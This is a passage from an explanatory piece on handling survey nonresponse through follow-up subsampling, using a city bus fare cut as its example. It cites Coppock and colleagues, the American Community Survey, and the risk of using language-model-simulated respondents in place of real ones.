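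Coppock and colleagues tested the approach in an online experiment with 1,980 people, who read an article describing US voters as either divided or focused on common ground. Of these, 536 did not complete a second survey ten days later. The article's effect on how polarized people thought the country was, measured on a scale from 0 to 6, had worst-case bounds of −1.54 and 1.71 points. The researchers then picked 100 of the 536 at random and offered them $4 instead of $1. Seventy-two answered, which narrowed the bounds to −0.34 and 0.57. These bounds couldn't show whether the article had any effect, but they ruled out a large one.

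This approach assumes that people give the same answer in the follow-up as they would have given the first time. Coppock and colleagues note that a different type of interview, a payment or a delay could change what people say. For example, cash riders might hesitate to support the cut in front of a driver who could lose a job. The city could use interviewers who don't work for the bus company, and ask some account riders the same questions in person to see whether their answers differ from their online ones.

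### What a follow-up costs

The number of interviews needed depends on how close the missing group's support is to the tipping point of 26.7%. If 20% of cash riders support the cut, about 140 interviews would usually give an interval that stays below that point. If 25% do, the city would need to interview about 1,400 of the 3,000. It could start with a small sample and then decide whether a firm answer is worth the cost of more interviews.

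Large surveys have followed up with samples of nonrespondents for decades. Thompson, Kaputa and Bechtel trace the practice to Hansen and Hurwitz in *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs*. In an older design of the American Community Survey, interviewers visited one-third of the households that had answered neither by mail nor by telephone, according to IPUMS's *Sample Design and Estimation in the American Community Survey*. The current survey samples about 298,000 addresses a month and still sends interviewers to only a subsample of those that don't respond, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Supporting Statement B*.

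### Agents that can't contact anyone

Many agents cannot interview bus passengers, and a city may not want them to try. An agent can still design the follow-up for city staff to carry out, including whom to sample, what to ask, how many answers to collect and which result would change its advice.

Sometimes existing records can replace an interview. *Double sampling for informatively missing data* (2022) discusses patients whose outcomes are missing from electronic health records. Researchers could telephone a sample of these patients, read their charts by hand or use software to extract the outcome from their clinical notes. For the old route closure, the clinic could choose 100 paper files at random and have someone check each for a missed appointment. This would reveal harms that nobody published, but only among people who had a file.

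If nobody can follow up, the agent should give the city the bounds and the tipping point, and explain that the majority depends on people who have not been asked.

### Simulated respondents

Asking a language model to play 200 cash riders can't replace asking real ones, though it would be fast and cheap and none would refuse. If 90 of the 200 simulated riders supported the cut, the agent could report 45% with a margin of 7 points, but that margin would describe only how much the model's answers vary. Simulating ten thousand riders would shrink it to about 1 point without adding any information about the city's cash riders.

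A simulated answer is an assumption about what the missing people would say. That assumption is doubtful, because models' feedback was still skewed when Spangher and colleagues told the models to write as particular kinds of people.

Simulations can still make a real sample more useful, as predictions do in CESS. Suppose a model predicts each cash rider's view from facts the city knows about all 3,000, and the predictions average 45% support. The city then interviews a random 200 and finds that the model overestimated their support by 25 points on average. Subtracting that error gives 20%. If the model's errors vary less from rider to rider than the riders' own answers do, this estimate is more precise than one from the interviews alone, so the city needs fewer interviews. But without any interviews, the city could not discover the 25-point error.
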